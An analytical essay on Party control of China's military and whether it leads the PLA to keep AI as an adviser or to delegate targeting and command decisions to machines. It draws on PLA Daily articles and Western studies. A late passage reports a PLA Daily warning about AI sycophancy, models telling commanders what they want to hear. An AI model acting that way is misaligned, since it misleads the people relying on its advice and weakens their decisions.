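# Party control of the Chinese military and the delegation of decisions to machines

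## What Party control and delegation to machines mean

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party and not to the Chinese state. Its members pledge loyalty to the Party, most of its officers belong to the Party, and the Party's leader, Xi Jinping, commands it personally. Xi also wants the PLA to build AI into its weapons and headquarters. Some analysts expect a Party that insists on control to keep decisions away from machines, while others expect a ruler who distrusts his generals to prefer delegating decisions to machines.

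### A Party army

*China's century of purges*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, recounts that Mao Zedong said in 1938 that the Party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the Party. The Party enforces this from inside the army. A committee of Party members decides major matters in each larger unit. A political commissar, an officer who shares leadership of the unit with its commander, runs what the PLA calls political work, which covers ideological education, personnel vetting, discipline and morale.

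The Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, is above them. It also commands the People's Armed Police and the militia, according to the Asia Society. Formally, the Party and the state each have a commission, but the same people sit on both, according to Sinocism's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*. Under the chairman responsibility system, the chairman personally has the final say on all major military matters. This rule has been in the state constitution since 1982 but was added to the Party charter only in 2017. At the end of October 2026, purges had emptied most of the commission's seven seats, leaving only Xi, the chairman, and one general, Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

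The Party wants its officers to be politically reliable, which means first of all loyal to the Party and its leader. At a conference on political work in 2024, Xi said that people "reliable and loyal to the Party" must always lead the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses PLA's political loyalty at crucial meeting* (2024). Two years later he told military delegates to the legislature that the PLA has no place for the disloyal or the corrupt, and that modern weapons belong in the hands of "politically committed personnel", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026).

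Reliability in this sense is a judgement about a person. The commissar controls promotions and keeps a political reliability dossier on the commander and every soldier in the unit, according to the newsletter China in Arms. An officer can be very good at his job and still be judged unreliable. It is hard to see how a machine could be judged this way, and Xi's phrase about weapons implies that a person is holding them.

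### Four jobs for a machine

The PLA is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. Intelligentization follows two other stages, mechanization (modern ships, aircraft and vehicles) and informatization (the networks that link them), as Stokes (2024) explained in testimony to a US congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. In 2020 Beijing set the goal of speeding up all three together by 2027.

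That goal leaves open who decides what. Delegation means letting a person or a machine make a choice that takes effect without anyone approving that particular choice. An admiral delegates when he orders a captain to sink any landing ship that crosses a certain line, but not if the captain must radio for permission before each shot. Delegation is also separate from killing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, is organised around this distinction. Software that reroutes fuel trucks by itself has been delegated a decision, though no violence is involved. An officer who identifies a ship and fires a missile at it uses violence without delegating anything to a machine.

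Military writers classify such arrangements by the human's role. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can interrupt, but the action goes ahead if he does nothing. A human out of the loop neither approves actions nor supervises them.

In a hypothetical example, the PLA sends thirty drones to search a stretch of sea for enemy warships. About two hundred vessels are in the area, most of them freighters and fishing boats.

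Suppose that the software only sorts data. It compares radar returns with camera images, labels each contact as a freighter, a trawler or a frigate, and puts the likely warships at the top of an officer's screen. The officer decides which contacts deserve a closer look and whether, when and with what to attack. He still gives up some control, because he will probably never look at the bottom of the list and so would miss a frigate mislabeled as a freighter. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Meaningful Human Command*, that a purely descriptive system influences the commander, as any information does, even though it recommends nothing.

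The software might also recommend a plan, such as sending six drones at the northern frigate from the west at 3:10 and holding the rest back for its escort. The officer can accept, change or refuse the plan, and no drone attacks until he answers. He is in the loop because he still decides whether to attack the ship, though he chooses from options the software composed. Decision support is AI that sorts information or proposes options while a human chooses. Stokes expects the PLA to use AI in this way for tactical and operational planning, a version of what Chinese military experts have called a "command brain".

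When the drones select and attack targets themselves, the officer makes his choices earlier, by setting limits before launch. He might confine the drones to a rectangle of sea, the next four hours, warships above a certain length and at most three attacks. Within those limits they find, pick and strike ships without asking him. They therefore meet the US Defense Department's test for an autonomous weapon, that it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The officer decides on the launch and the limits, and he can recall the drones while the radio link lasts, but he never decides that a particular ship should sink. If the enemy jams the link, he goes from on the loop to out of the loop mid-mission, without anyone having chosen that.

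Software might also command other units. Once the drones have found the frigate, the software could order a missile battery on the coast to fire, move a submarine to cut off the escort and divert two crewed aircraft. People would carry out these orders without a superior approving each one. A human would still decide the aim of the operation, which units the software may direct, and whether to take command back. But that person would have handed over authority over soldiers, which in the PLA a commander and a commissar hold together under a Party committee. Software that gives orders replaces part of that hierarchy, which drones that pick their own targets leave unchanged. Hepworth and colleagues cite an experiment by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than in teams where the machine gave the directions, though Chinese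 soldiers may feel differently.

Recommendations and delegated choices are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. An officer who receives a new plan every twenty seconds, with no time to look at the images, approves all of them and decides very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* warns that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful" in this way. Hepworth and colleagues therefore hold that meaningful control requires, among other things, enough time to understand the incoming information and a working means to intervene.

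Chinese official language fits more than one of these cases. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). An officer who approves each shot meets that requirement, and so, arguably, does one who can recall the drones.

The PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, leaves similar room for delegation. Lim (2026) searched thousands of its articles for *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* and found writers insisting year after year that final authority rests with the human commander. Yet when the same writers discuss the three loop positions, they describe commanders who delegate bounded autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. Drones that attack inside a rectangle of sea would fit that description. In 2018 China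 publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Hepworth and colleagues judge the criteria it attached to be technologically and logically implausible.

Armies delegated decisions long before they had software. In mission command, a superior tells subordinates the aim and leaves the method to them. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. It relies on trust in junior officers' judgement and asks them to take initiative. To the writer in China in Arms, that initiative seems close to the opposite of the PLA's rigid hierarchy and shared command.

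Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. In the assessment they reproduce, machines clearly meet the requirements for competence and accepting risk, get mixed ratings on understanding the commander's intent and on initiative, and fail on mutual trust. The lack of mutual trust may matter less for the PLA than for NATO, because the Party does not rely on trust in junior officers to run its army.

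### The ruler and the general

Economists and political scientists call the Party's difficulty with its officers a principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to do what you want. Here the Party is the principal and its officers are the agents.

The general has hidden information because he knows which of his missiles would probably fail, while the ruler knows only what is in the report. There is also hidden action, since the ruler can see that an exercise succeeded but not whether the staff rehearsed it from a script. Their aims conflict too. The ruler wants an army that can win and will never turn on him, while the general may want promotion or money, or may want to stay out of a war he thinks China would lose.

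The problem arises only when a general's aims differ from the ruler's and the ruler cannot see everything the general does. A general who wanted exactly what the ruler wants could keep secrets without doing harm, and a disloyal one could do little if the ruler saw everything. The CMC has itself named some symptoms of this problem. Lim notes that its disciplinary rules of late 2025 caution units against faking their readiness for war and inventing training results.

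A ruler can choose loyal agents, watch them and punish them, but somebody has to do the choosing and the watching. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders describes a tacit bargain, dating back to Deng Xiaoping, in which the PLA received considerable autonomy in military affairs in return for political loyalty. The commissars and discipline inspectors who watched the PLA were part of it, so it in effect policed itself. But a commissar is also an agent with secrets and aims of his own, so he needs watching too. The chairman cannot do the job alone. He has the right to decide everything, but high-level attention is, in Saunders's phrase, "the scarcest resource in government". Saunders suspects that Xi had concluded, before the latest purges, that this way of running the PLA was not working.

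### Two arguments about machines

According to the reluctance argument, the Party controls the PLA by leaving decisions to people it has vetted and can overrule. The Party can neither vet nor overrule a machine that chooses for itself, so Party control makes the PLA unwilling to delegate decisions to machines.

According to the substitution argument, a ruler who cannot trust his officers gains little by reserving decisions for them. Obedient machines have no careers, factions or ambitions, so the more he distrusts his officers, the more he will want to replace them with machines.

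Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, comes close to the first view. An operator who launches an autonomous weapon at some point gives up control of it, which Metcalf considers unacceptable under the PLA doctrine of the time. He describes the PLA as trying to reconcile the benefits of autonomy with the absolute control that the Party demands. This is partly inference, since he found that the PLA writings he examined do not mention the Party when they discuss AI ethics. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul make the substitution argument in a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article. As Lim summarises it, China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

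Stokes discussed the two possibilities in 2024 without choosing between them. Commanders might avoid AI because they cannot explain or predict its behaviour and fear that they do not control it, while the leaders above them might trust programmable machines more than they trust people.

Both arguments can also be true at different levels of command. Sinking a foreign warship could start a war, and there is no sign that Xi would let any other person or a machine make that decision. Stokes expected Beijing to hesitate to use AI for strategic and political decisions, partly because the technology was immature and partly because the leaders insist on tight political control, above all of nuclear weapons.

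At the tactical level, once someone senior has ordered an attack, it matters little politically which of two frigates a drone hits. A machine that stays within its assigned area may suit the Party better there than a captain who acts on his own judgment. Larry Wortzel, an analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2025), sees roughly this split between high-level and low-level decisions. Xi has agreed with the United States to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, while PLA writings on the operational and tactical levels show "an aggressive push" towards autonomous systems and AI-enabled kill chains, the sequences that run from finding a target to striking it.

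The arguments conflict at the middle levels of command, in the fleet and theatre headquarters where staffs combine ships, aircraft and missiles into one operation. Decisions there are important enough for the Party to want vetted people making them, and complicated enough for it to want machines to help if it thinks those people lack the ability. Bresnick and his colleagues are writing about decision support, so their prediction could come true without any formal delegation, because a general would still approve every plan. But an inexperienced officer with an impatient superior may approve whatever detailed plan the machine recommends, and the machine would then in practice be making decisions that the army officially reserves for him.

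## How a Party committee decides in a PLA unit

A unit's Party committee decides its major matters. The commander is a member, but another officer usually chairs the committee. Any machine that helps to decide these matters, or decides them by itself, has to fit into the committee's work.

### From the platoon to the chairman

Party organisation reaches down to the platoon, where the Party members form a small group. A company has a Party branch, a battalion has a grassroots Party committee, and brigades and group armies (formations of several brigades) have full Party committees, according to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army study. Every unit from the company up also has a political officer, who is a political instructor in companies and battalions and a commissar in larger units. The commissar has a political department to administer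 political work.

Five or six leading members of each full committee form a standing committee that runs the unit from day to day, according to *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* by the Singaporean major Yuhan Lim (2026). It decides all "major issues", including military affairs, political work, personnel and logistics. Promotions also need the committee's approval, so the same few people decide whether to attack and who is promoted.

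The commander and the commissar have equal authority. From the company branch upwards, the commissar is normally the committee's secretary and the commander his deputy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*. The exceptions it gives are commanders who were once political officers, such as the former air force chief Qiao Qingchen. The commissar answers to the commissar of the next higher unit rather than to the commander. He does not formally rate the commander, but he reports on the commander's loyalty. According to Yuhan Lim, he also gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance.

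In the PLA's formula, the leading officers divide responsibility under the collective leadership of the Party committee. The committee decides together, then the commander carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part. The Party restated this principle in its 2020 regulations on Party building in the military. The CMC's Political Work Department, in an official explanation of the regulations translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "collective leadership" among the principles that guarantee the Party's absolute leadership of the army.

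Revised regulations on political work took effect soon afterwards, according to Xinhua's *Revised regulation on military political work released* (2021). But *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」* (2021), by the Taiwanese colonels 陳 and 莊, noted that Beijing had not released the full text. Foreign accounts of the details rely on older material, and much of what T2COM cites dates from 1995 to 2004.

Each larger unit also has a discipline inspection commission, which supervises Party members and punishes those who break Party rules. The 2020 regulations extended these commissions to temporary units and to the theatre commands, the PLA's regional joint headquarters. They also settled which Party organisation leads troops on a combat mission, so that units remain under Party leadership in the field. The navy had used a similar arrangement in 1989, when a Chinese nuclear submarine first trained beyond the first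 island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan. The commander of a submarine base headed a temporary Party committee on board, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command*.

The services have their own Party committees. *Sailing Thousands of Miles Without Losing Course* (Becker and Waidelich, 2026) describes how the Navy's standing committee directs its personnel, training, procurement, logistics and readiness under the CMC. A large purchase of AI software for the fleet would presumably fall within its powers, so Party committees can influence what the machines do long before a brigade commander uses one.

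At the top, the chairman responsibility system replaces collective leadership and gives Xi the final say. Unlike a brigade commander, who can lose a vote in his own committee, the chairman cannot be overruled. Jaehwan Lim, who searched the PLA Daily articles, argues that the CMC can no longer function as a Party committee with only two members left. He suggests that Xi may tolerate this because authority over operations now runs through Xi and his personal staff.

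Undermining the chairman responsibility system is also an offence. In January 2026 the authorities placed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff, under investigation. The official explanations accused them of undermining the system, among other things, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026).

### A brigade plans an attack

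In a hypothetical case that follows the procedure T2COM describes, a group army orders a brigade one afternoon to seize a river crossing by dawn.

The group army's commander sends the order to the unit's commander. The unit's commissar may receive separate instructions from the group army's commissar, for example about how to treat the town on the far bank. The staff then compiles what it knows about the river's depth, the enemy's guns and how many of the unit's own vehicles still run. At this stage, software could combine drone pictures and unit reports into one map.

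Next the staff drafts options. The brigade could cross upstream in the dark, cross downstream behind smoke, or pretend to do one and do the other. Software could draft twenty such plans and rank them by expected losses. PLA Daily's writers accept this role for AI, according to Jaehwan Lim. But a committee with little time will probably look at only the top three, so whoever chose to rank the plans by losses rather than speed will have narrowed the debate before it begins.

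The commissar, as secretary, convenes the standing committee, and the commander explains the plans. The members might argue about ammunition, casualties, and whether an attack through a town fits the political instructions. Then they vote, and the commander and the commissar should both accept the result as final. Software could answer members' questions, perhaps by simulating a night crossing, but it has no vote.

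The committee could also delegate at this point, for example by voting that armed drones may attack any military vehicle on the far bank between three and six in the morning. Its members would then have decided collectively, in keeping with the formula, that nobody will approve the individual strikes. The principle of collective leadership does not obviously forbid this, though a cautious committee could refuse.

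T2COM's comparison of American and Chinese command leaves the meaning of the commander's approval a little unclear. In the PLA process it describes, the staff develops the plan, the committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. But if the committee's vote is final, a commander who lost the vote has little left to approve. His signature may matter mostly because it shows who will carry out the plan.

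During the attack the commander directs the battalions and the artillery, while the commissar looks after morale, discipline and psychological operations against the defenders. The drones would come under the commander, who would have to answer for what they hit, although the committee had set their limits. Software that moved artillery fire from one battalion to another without his approval would take over part of his job.

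After the attack, the committee can look at how its decision turned out, and it must review anything the commander or the commissar decided without it. Software could help here too, since the members would learn more from drone video and an automatic log of orders than from the commander's own report. The same records would help the Party watch its officers, which is one aim of using AI in political work.

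### Deciding first and reporting afterwards

In an emergency, the PLA allows a leader to decide at once without assembling the committee, provided that he refers the decision to it afterwards for review and inspection. Suppose that during a river crossing the enemy destroys a brigade's bridge, and a scout finds an unguarded ford nearby. The commander has perhaps twenty minutes before the enemy notices, so he can decide whether to use the ford without first consulting the committee. According to T2COM, both the commander and the political officer have this right, while Yuhan Lim mentions only the commander. T2COM takes the rule from a Chinese military encyclopedia of the 1990s, so the current wording may differ.

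Air University's *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA* says that neither leader can decide alone, that anyone who fails to consult the other may end up before the Party committee, and that the commander cannot exercise any initiative. That seems too strong if the emergency rule works at all. But in both accounts the committee judges the commander afterward, and Yuhan Lim concedes that the PLA's idea of an emergency may be too vague for a clean switch from two leaders to one.

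The vagueness matters to the commander at the river. If he sends his reserve battalion to the ford and it gets across, the committee will probably endorse his decision. If he loses the battalion, a committee chaired by the commissar will ask whether he really had no time to call the commissar. A careful commander would probably call first and lose some of his twenty minutes.

Faster weapons would turn more decisions into emergencies. A committee cannot meet in the four minutes before a swarm of enemy drones arrives, so it would have to approve the use of automatic defences hours or days in advance. The emergency rule does not suit software well, because it depends on a person who knows he will have to justify his actions afterwards. The officer who switched on the defence could report to the committee, but he would be explaining shots he did not choose. The committee could sensibly judge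 only his decision to switch it on and the limits that he or the committee had set.

### Whether two leaders slow the army down

Analysts disagree about how dual leadership affects the PLA in war. T2COM lists delay first among the system's weaknesses, because the commander and the commissar need to agree and the committee has to approve. It advises American forces to worsen the delay by sowing confusion in the committee's deliberations. In a summary of their report *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?* for the research organisation RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) expect the friction to remain even if Beijing fully embraces mission command. They add that the PLA tends to micromanage, so frontline units may gain autonomy in name only.

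Delay matters most against a moving target. According to Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (2026), a salvo of 7 to 33 long-range missiles might have an 80 percent probability of hitting a ship if the sequence from finding the target to striking it takes 15 minutes. If it takes two hours, the ship could be almost anywhere in a much larger area, and the attacker would need more than 100 missiles. These figures show how many more missiles a slow organisation would need, but not that Party committees make the PLA slow. The article attributes the slowness mostly to officers who pass decisions upward to avoid political errors, which they could also do under a single commander.

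Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) describes "skip echelon" command, in which senior military and political leaders bypass the chain of command and send orders directly to lower formations. This could be quicker than passing orders through every headquarters, but it would leave the Party committees in between with nothing to decide.

Two equal leaders may also disagree. The dangers Yuhan Lim lists include contradictory orders, subordinates who take sides, and a commander or commissar who hides his doubts to avoid conflict. Wortzel (2024) writes in *The PLA and Mission Command* that the commissar tends to dominate the command the two officially share, because of his hold over promotions and security files. Some scholars Lim cites believe instead that commissars have always been the junior partners, because commanders and their subordinates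 outnumber political officers when decisions are collective.

Yuhan Lim thinks the evidence for this is uncertain, and cites a scene from *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the Chinese navy co-produced. A captain hesitates between taking rescued civilians out to sea and waiting for marines still ashore. His commissar draws him aside and reminds him how much the civilians' safety matters politically, and the captain then decides. The film shows how the navy would like the relationship between captain and commissar to look, which is quite different from how Wortzel describes it.

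Some PLA officers seem to find the present system too rigid. Wortzel discusses a 2022 article in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA doctrinal journal, in which four officers implied that the PLA should study mission command and perhaps adopt it. They protected themselves with quotations from Engels and Mao. Wortzel takes the article's publication as a sign that at least some senior people have doubts about dual command, though he sees no debate in the PLA about abolishing the commissars. The Soviet army, by contrast, eventually returned to one-man command.

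Yuhan Lim also gives the fullest defence of the system. Most military decisions are not urgent, he argues, and Western commanders also consult their staffs and deputies before making important ones. A disagreement between two leaders can expose a mistake that one would have made alone. When there is no time to consult, the emergency rule in principle gives the unit a single leader.

Committees can also do much of their work before fighting starts. PLA Daily (2021) reported that at one meeting the Party committee of the 77th Group Army, which trains for war in high, cold mountains, set new requirements for its commanders' training. The group army tested officers in stages on command skills, stratagem and practical ability. In one exercise, the commander of a special operations brigade had to assess the situation on the spot and improvise a plan for the plateau. The committee had decided what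 a competent commander should be able to do and left him to do it. An official newspaper is likely to choose a flattering example, and an exercise can't show how the arrangement would work in war. Still, a committee that has trained its commanders this way has less to discuss when orders arrive.

Another reply to the critics is that commissars know more about fighting than they used to. The evidence comes mainly from the navy. Since 2014 the navy has tested commissars on naval operations much as it tests captains, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Political commissars are a mainstay of the Chinese navy*, which reports on Benson and Yang's *Party on the Bridge*, a study of commissars aboard Chinese warships. Yang says the training has enabled commissars to plan and even lead combat operations, according to RSIS's *Political Commissars are a Mainstay of the Chinese Navy* (2020).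 In mid-2018 the navy began to appoint commissars as "mission commanders", a title it had previously reserved for military commanders.

When Chinese and Vietnamese forces clashed at Johnson South Reef in March 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced her captain and directed the fight. A unit with two people who can command is harder to paralyse by killing one of them. Some officers have held both roles. Yuhan Lim cites a study which found that five past commissars of the air force had earlier held senior commands and that three later commanded the whole service.

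Training does not settle whether the captain or the commissar is in charge. USNI News' *Political Commissars on Chinese Warships Play Crucial Role in Interactions With Foreign Vessels* (2020) reports a warning from Benson, a US Navy commander, that a Chinese warship's aggressive manoeuvre may be the commissar's decision rather than a rogue captain's. An American captain trying to predict the ship's next move therefore has to consider both officers. Martinson, in *Blue Water Command*, a study of authority on Chinese warships, writes that until very recently the navy did not give captains ultimate authority on important missions. Longer voyages, on which a clumsy move could start an armed clash, forced it to reconsider how much authority captains need, and it has been improving its commissars as well.

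Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of decisions in mind. When the staff has a night to prepare an attack, half an hour of committee discussion takes up little of that time and may improve the plan. The critics have a stronger case when communications fail or the enemy does something unexpected, because the unit's response then depends on a vague emergency rule and the commander's willingness to use it.

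Analysts also differ on how AI would affect this system. T2COM reports that the PLA is examining AI as a way to streamline its decisions. Wortzel told The Washington Times that dual command may hinder rapid decisions with AI, and *Small Wars Journal* suggests that AI agents might speed up the flow of information to junior officers who still do not dare to act on it. The effect depends largely on whether planning or approval takes longer. If the staff needs five hours to write a plan and the committee needs thirty minutes to approve it, software could save most of that time without changing the commissar's role. If the committee is the slow part, plans written faster will still wait for a meeting, and the brigade will speed up only if the committee approves in advance what a commander or a machine may do without asking.

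## The argument that Party control discourages delegation

A Party committee could vote to let armed drones attack on their own for three hours. According to the reluctance argument it will rarely want to, and the PLA will use AI mainly to advise people. The argument has four steps:

1. Command in the PLA is political authority, and it belongs to people whom the Party has vetted.
2. The Party can neither vet a machine nor hold it responsible.
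3. The PLA punishes commanders who act without authorization.
4. Commanders and the Party will therefore keep machines to giving advice.

The prediction at the end depends on an assumption missing from the list, that an officer who lets a machine choose gives up authority. Armies have long laid minefields, and an officer who lays one gives up the choice of which vehicle it destroys without being thought to give up command. If the Party thinks about armed drones the way it presumably thinks about mines, the PLA could delegate a great deal even if every premise is true.

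### Authority that belongs to people

The claim that command in the PLA is political has the best support of the four. According to T2COM, dual leadership is meant to keep military operations in line with Party directives. Wortzel adds that when Xi asks the PLA to innovate, he means developing new weapons and new ways to control them, not letting officers interpret a superior's intent for themselves. A Party that gives vetted people so little discretion seems likely to give software even less.

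It is less clear that this is why the PLA insists on human command. Jaehwan Lim has the most systematic evidence on the reasons the army gives. He searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026, and used keywords to find about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then sorted these by theme using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, with no hand coding. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides". Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

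Much of that increase reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI. The number of articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the number that link AI to command roughly tripled. Relative to the number of articles on AI and command, the writers insisted on the human commander only slightly more often in 2025 than in 2018. Lim's finding is still useful because it shows that the message has kept pace with the enthusiasm for AI, which might have drowned it out.

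These writers give overwhelmingly military reasons. Articles that base their case on the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber those that base it on Party control by well over 20 to one. A typical argument, from 2025, is that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. Hardly anyone writes that commanders are indispensable because they embody the Party's authority.

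This fits poorly with the reluctance argument, which puts the Party at the centre. Metcalf had noticed the same absence in the PLA writings on AI ethics that he examined. But the ratio measures vocabulary, and Lim warns against reading too much into it because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. He points out that defending the commander's prerogatives also protects the officer corps from encroachment by algorithms or politicians. If he is right, officers have their own motive to limit the role of machines, and the Party may not share it. Another possible explanation is that writers for PLA Daily take Party leadership for granted and so don't mention it in articles about targeting software.

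### Vetting and blaming a machine

A political reliability dossier makes no sense for software. But unlike a political department vetting a general, engineers can run software through the same simulated river crossing ten thousand times, change one detail and run it again, then install the best version in every brigade.

They can also try to build politics into it. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, examined the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a strategy book from China's National Defense University that treats intelligentization as inseparable from Party guidance. Mayer infers that Chinese military AI will have to meet standards of political reliability, possibly through ideological filters on its training data, operating limits or answers. Such a machine could not be loyal in Xi's sense of the word, but the Party might accept one that behaves as it wants.

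However, tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of, and this matters more as machines become more capable. In *把握军事智能体建设规律* (PLA Daily, August 2026, republished on the PLA's website, 中国军网), three PLA writers argue that the more autonomous a military AI agent is, the less predictable its behaviour is, and that one misjudgement on a confused battlefield could set off a catastrophic chain of events. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (PLA Daily, 2026) argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

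The Party could vet a drone that compares ship silhouettes with a list quite thoroughly. It could not do the same for an agent that plans a whole operation, because no one can list in advance the situations the agent will meet. The claim that machines cannot be vetted is therefore weak for simple weapons and fairly strong for systems that act like a commander.

Responsibility is harder to engineer, because the threat of a ruined career or a court martial cannot deter a drone. A person can still answer for what the drone does, as an officer answers for where he lays a minefield. The paper on AI agents asks who should bear responsibility when an agent decides by itself to kill, and calls this an ethical question that armies must answer if they are to win future wars. It proposes rules that would divide responsibility among the people involved, but does not conclude that agents must never make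 such decisions.

Suppose a committee approves an area of sea for drone operations, and a brigade launches drones that sink a ferry because their software mistook it for a landing ship. The committee set the limits, the commander gave the launch order and a laboratory trained the software. If the Party punishes the commander for a choice he did not make, other commanders will avoid using their drones. If it punishes no one, it gives up its usual means of making officers careful. Writing rules on responsibility beforehand would help, but officers would still have to accept blame for events they could not foresee. Every army faces this problem, but it is somewhat worse in a system where superiors look for someone to blame.

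### Officers who fear being wrong

The claim that the PLA punishes unauthorized initiative is based more on rules and incentives than on known cases. A commander who decides alone in an emergency must justify the decision to the Party committee afterwards. Lim notes that the CMC's disciplinary regulations of late 2025 list incomplete implementation of the chairman responsibility system as a fault. The accusations against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli concerned the same system, but the fall of two top commanders is weak evidence of how the PLA treats a battalion commander who makes an unauthorized tactical decision.

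The PLA also sometimes asks for initiative. Wortzel describes a live-fire exercise in 2018 in which trainee non-commissioned officers, who had previously only carried out an instructor's orders at their own posts, ran every function of a missile-firing unit. PLA Daily called it a "baby step". In 2021 the newspaper published an article in favour of letting subordinates choose the methods and means of a task. PLA officers can apparently show initiative safely when a superior has told them to. This initiative is limited, but a superior could extend it to the use of drones.

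Fear of punishment gives an officer a good reason not to switch on a weapon that chooses its own targets, but it could also make him rely on software that only advises. Suppose a captain's software recommends withdrawing while his own judgement tells him to attack. If he attacks and loses his ship, he alone is to blame. If he withdraws and the enemy escapes, he can show the inquiry what the software recommended. A nervous captain will follow the recommendation, and the record will show that he made the decision himself.

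PLA writers have a similar worry. In *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, a December 2026 PLA Daily article on 中国军网 about how to master AI while embracing it, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan write that some commanders easily become dependent on algorithms and may even hand over the final decision in matters of life and death. They attribute this to the appeal of plans that look nearly perfect. Fear of blame, which they do not mention, would have the same effect.

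Limiting machines to giving advice would not remove this danger. The South China Morning Post reported on a PLA Daily article about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. The writer called it a "severe threat" to the military, partly because it would lower the quality of command decisions. An officer who wants cover for a decision could easily get it from a sycophantic model.

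### Whether PLA writers keep machines to advice

The statement of the official position best known abroad comes from a PLA Daily article that several newspapers reported on in January 2025. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the preferred model is "humans plan and AI executes", in which people devise the strategy and tactics and the technology carries them out with some human oversight. The Week (2025) reports that the article also describes machines analysing while commanders decide.

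The two formulas differ in how much they let machines decide. A machine that analyses for a commander who then decides is only advising, but one that executes a human plan may be choosing which ship to hit, as the drones in the rectangle of sea do. The slogan reserves planning for people, as the reluctance argument would predict, but it lets machines do more than advise.

Articles from the second half of 2026 set similar limits on delegation. Sun and Li want a human to be the last and most important "gate" on any plan that software produces, and to take back control at once if the system's orders conflict with the design of the operation. They accept that some units will find and strike targets on their own, but they want the commander to intervene "moderately", at the main actions, the key points and the thresholds for action. They write that delegating authority is the means and keeping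 control of it is the bottom line. Writing on AI agents likewise calls for a human in the loop, but also for the PLA to settle which steps people should lead and which an agent should complete by itself.

Sun and Li also make one of the rarer political arguments. They write that units acting without rules might pursue destruction for its own sake, break the rules of engagement and even cross "political bottom lines". This is a brief version of the reluctance argument, but Sun and Li use it to call for clear rules and continued supervision, and they leave room for autonomous strikes within those limits.

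Others describe machines doing more than advising a commander on a screen. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an essay on how intelligentized war changes the way armies think, 张 and 孟 (2026) describe a division of labour in which the human brain judges quality and the machine judges quantity. They picture soldiers, drones, sensors and headquarters as nodes in a network, each with some ability to observe and judge without waiting for orders. If the enemy knocks out a command post, the remaining nodes share information and keep the basic cycle of perception and decision going.

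*善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (解放军报, October 2026), an essay on "flexible command", offers a compromise, recommending "dynamic delegation" on condition that the PLA upholds centralized and unified command. Dynamic delegation presumably means that headquarters can widen or withdraw authority as the battle changes. The essay states the condition before the recommendation, as such essays nearly always do.

This mixture is not new. An earlier survey, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), found that most Chinese writers expected people to stay in command at the strategic level but have only limited control at tactical levels, while a minority disagreed.

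For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. He found that 132 dealt with the military use of AI, including 40 on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations to influence how people think and 10 on situational awareness.

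Many of the writers worried that unmanned weapons would escape control, that biased training data would cause malfunctions, and that fighting would move too fast for politicians to manage and would escalate. Some wanted a human in the loop for legal and ethical reasons. Others expected AI to take over in three phases. In the first, it would help commanders think, for example by finding similar battles in history. In the second, it would write reconnaissance plans, fire plans and then entire operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, it would dominate decision-making from planning to combat.

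One argument for the third phase was that AI had already outscored more than 90 percent of candidates in the US bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad, so it would probably surpass most commanders too. That is a big leap, because exam questions have set answers while an opponent in battle adapts. Still, the army's own newspaper published a PLA writer's claim that most of the army's commanders would one day be worse than a machine. Takagi sorted the articles by subject rather than by opinion, so the counts do not show how common this view was.

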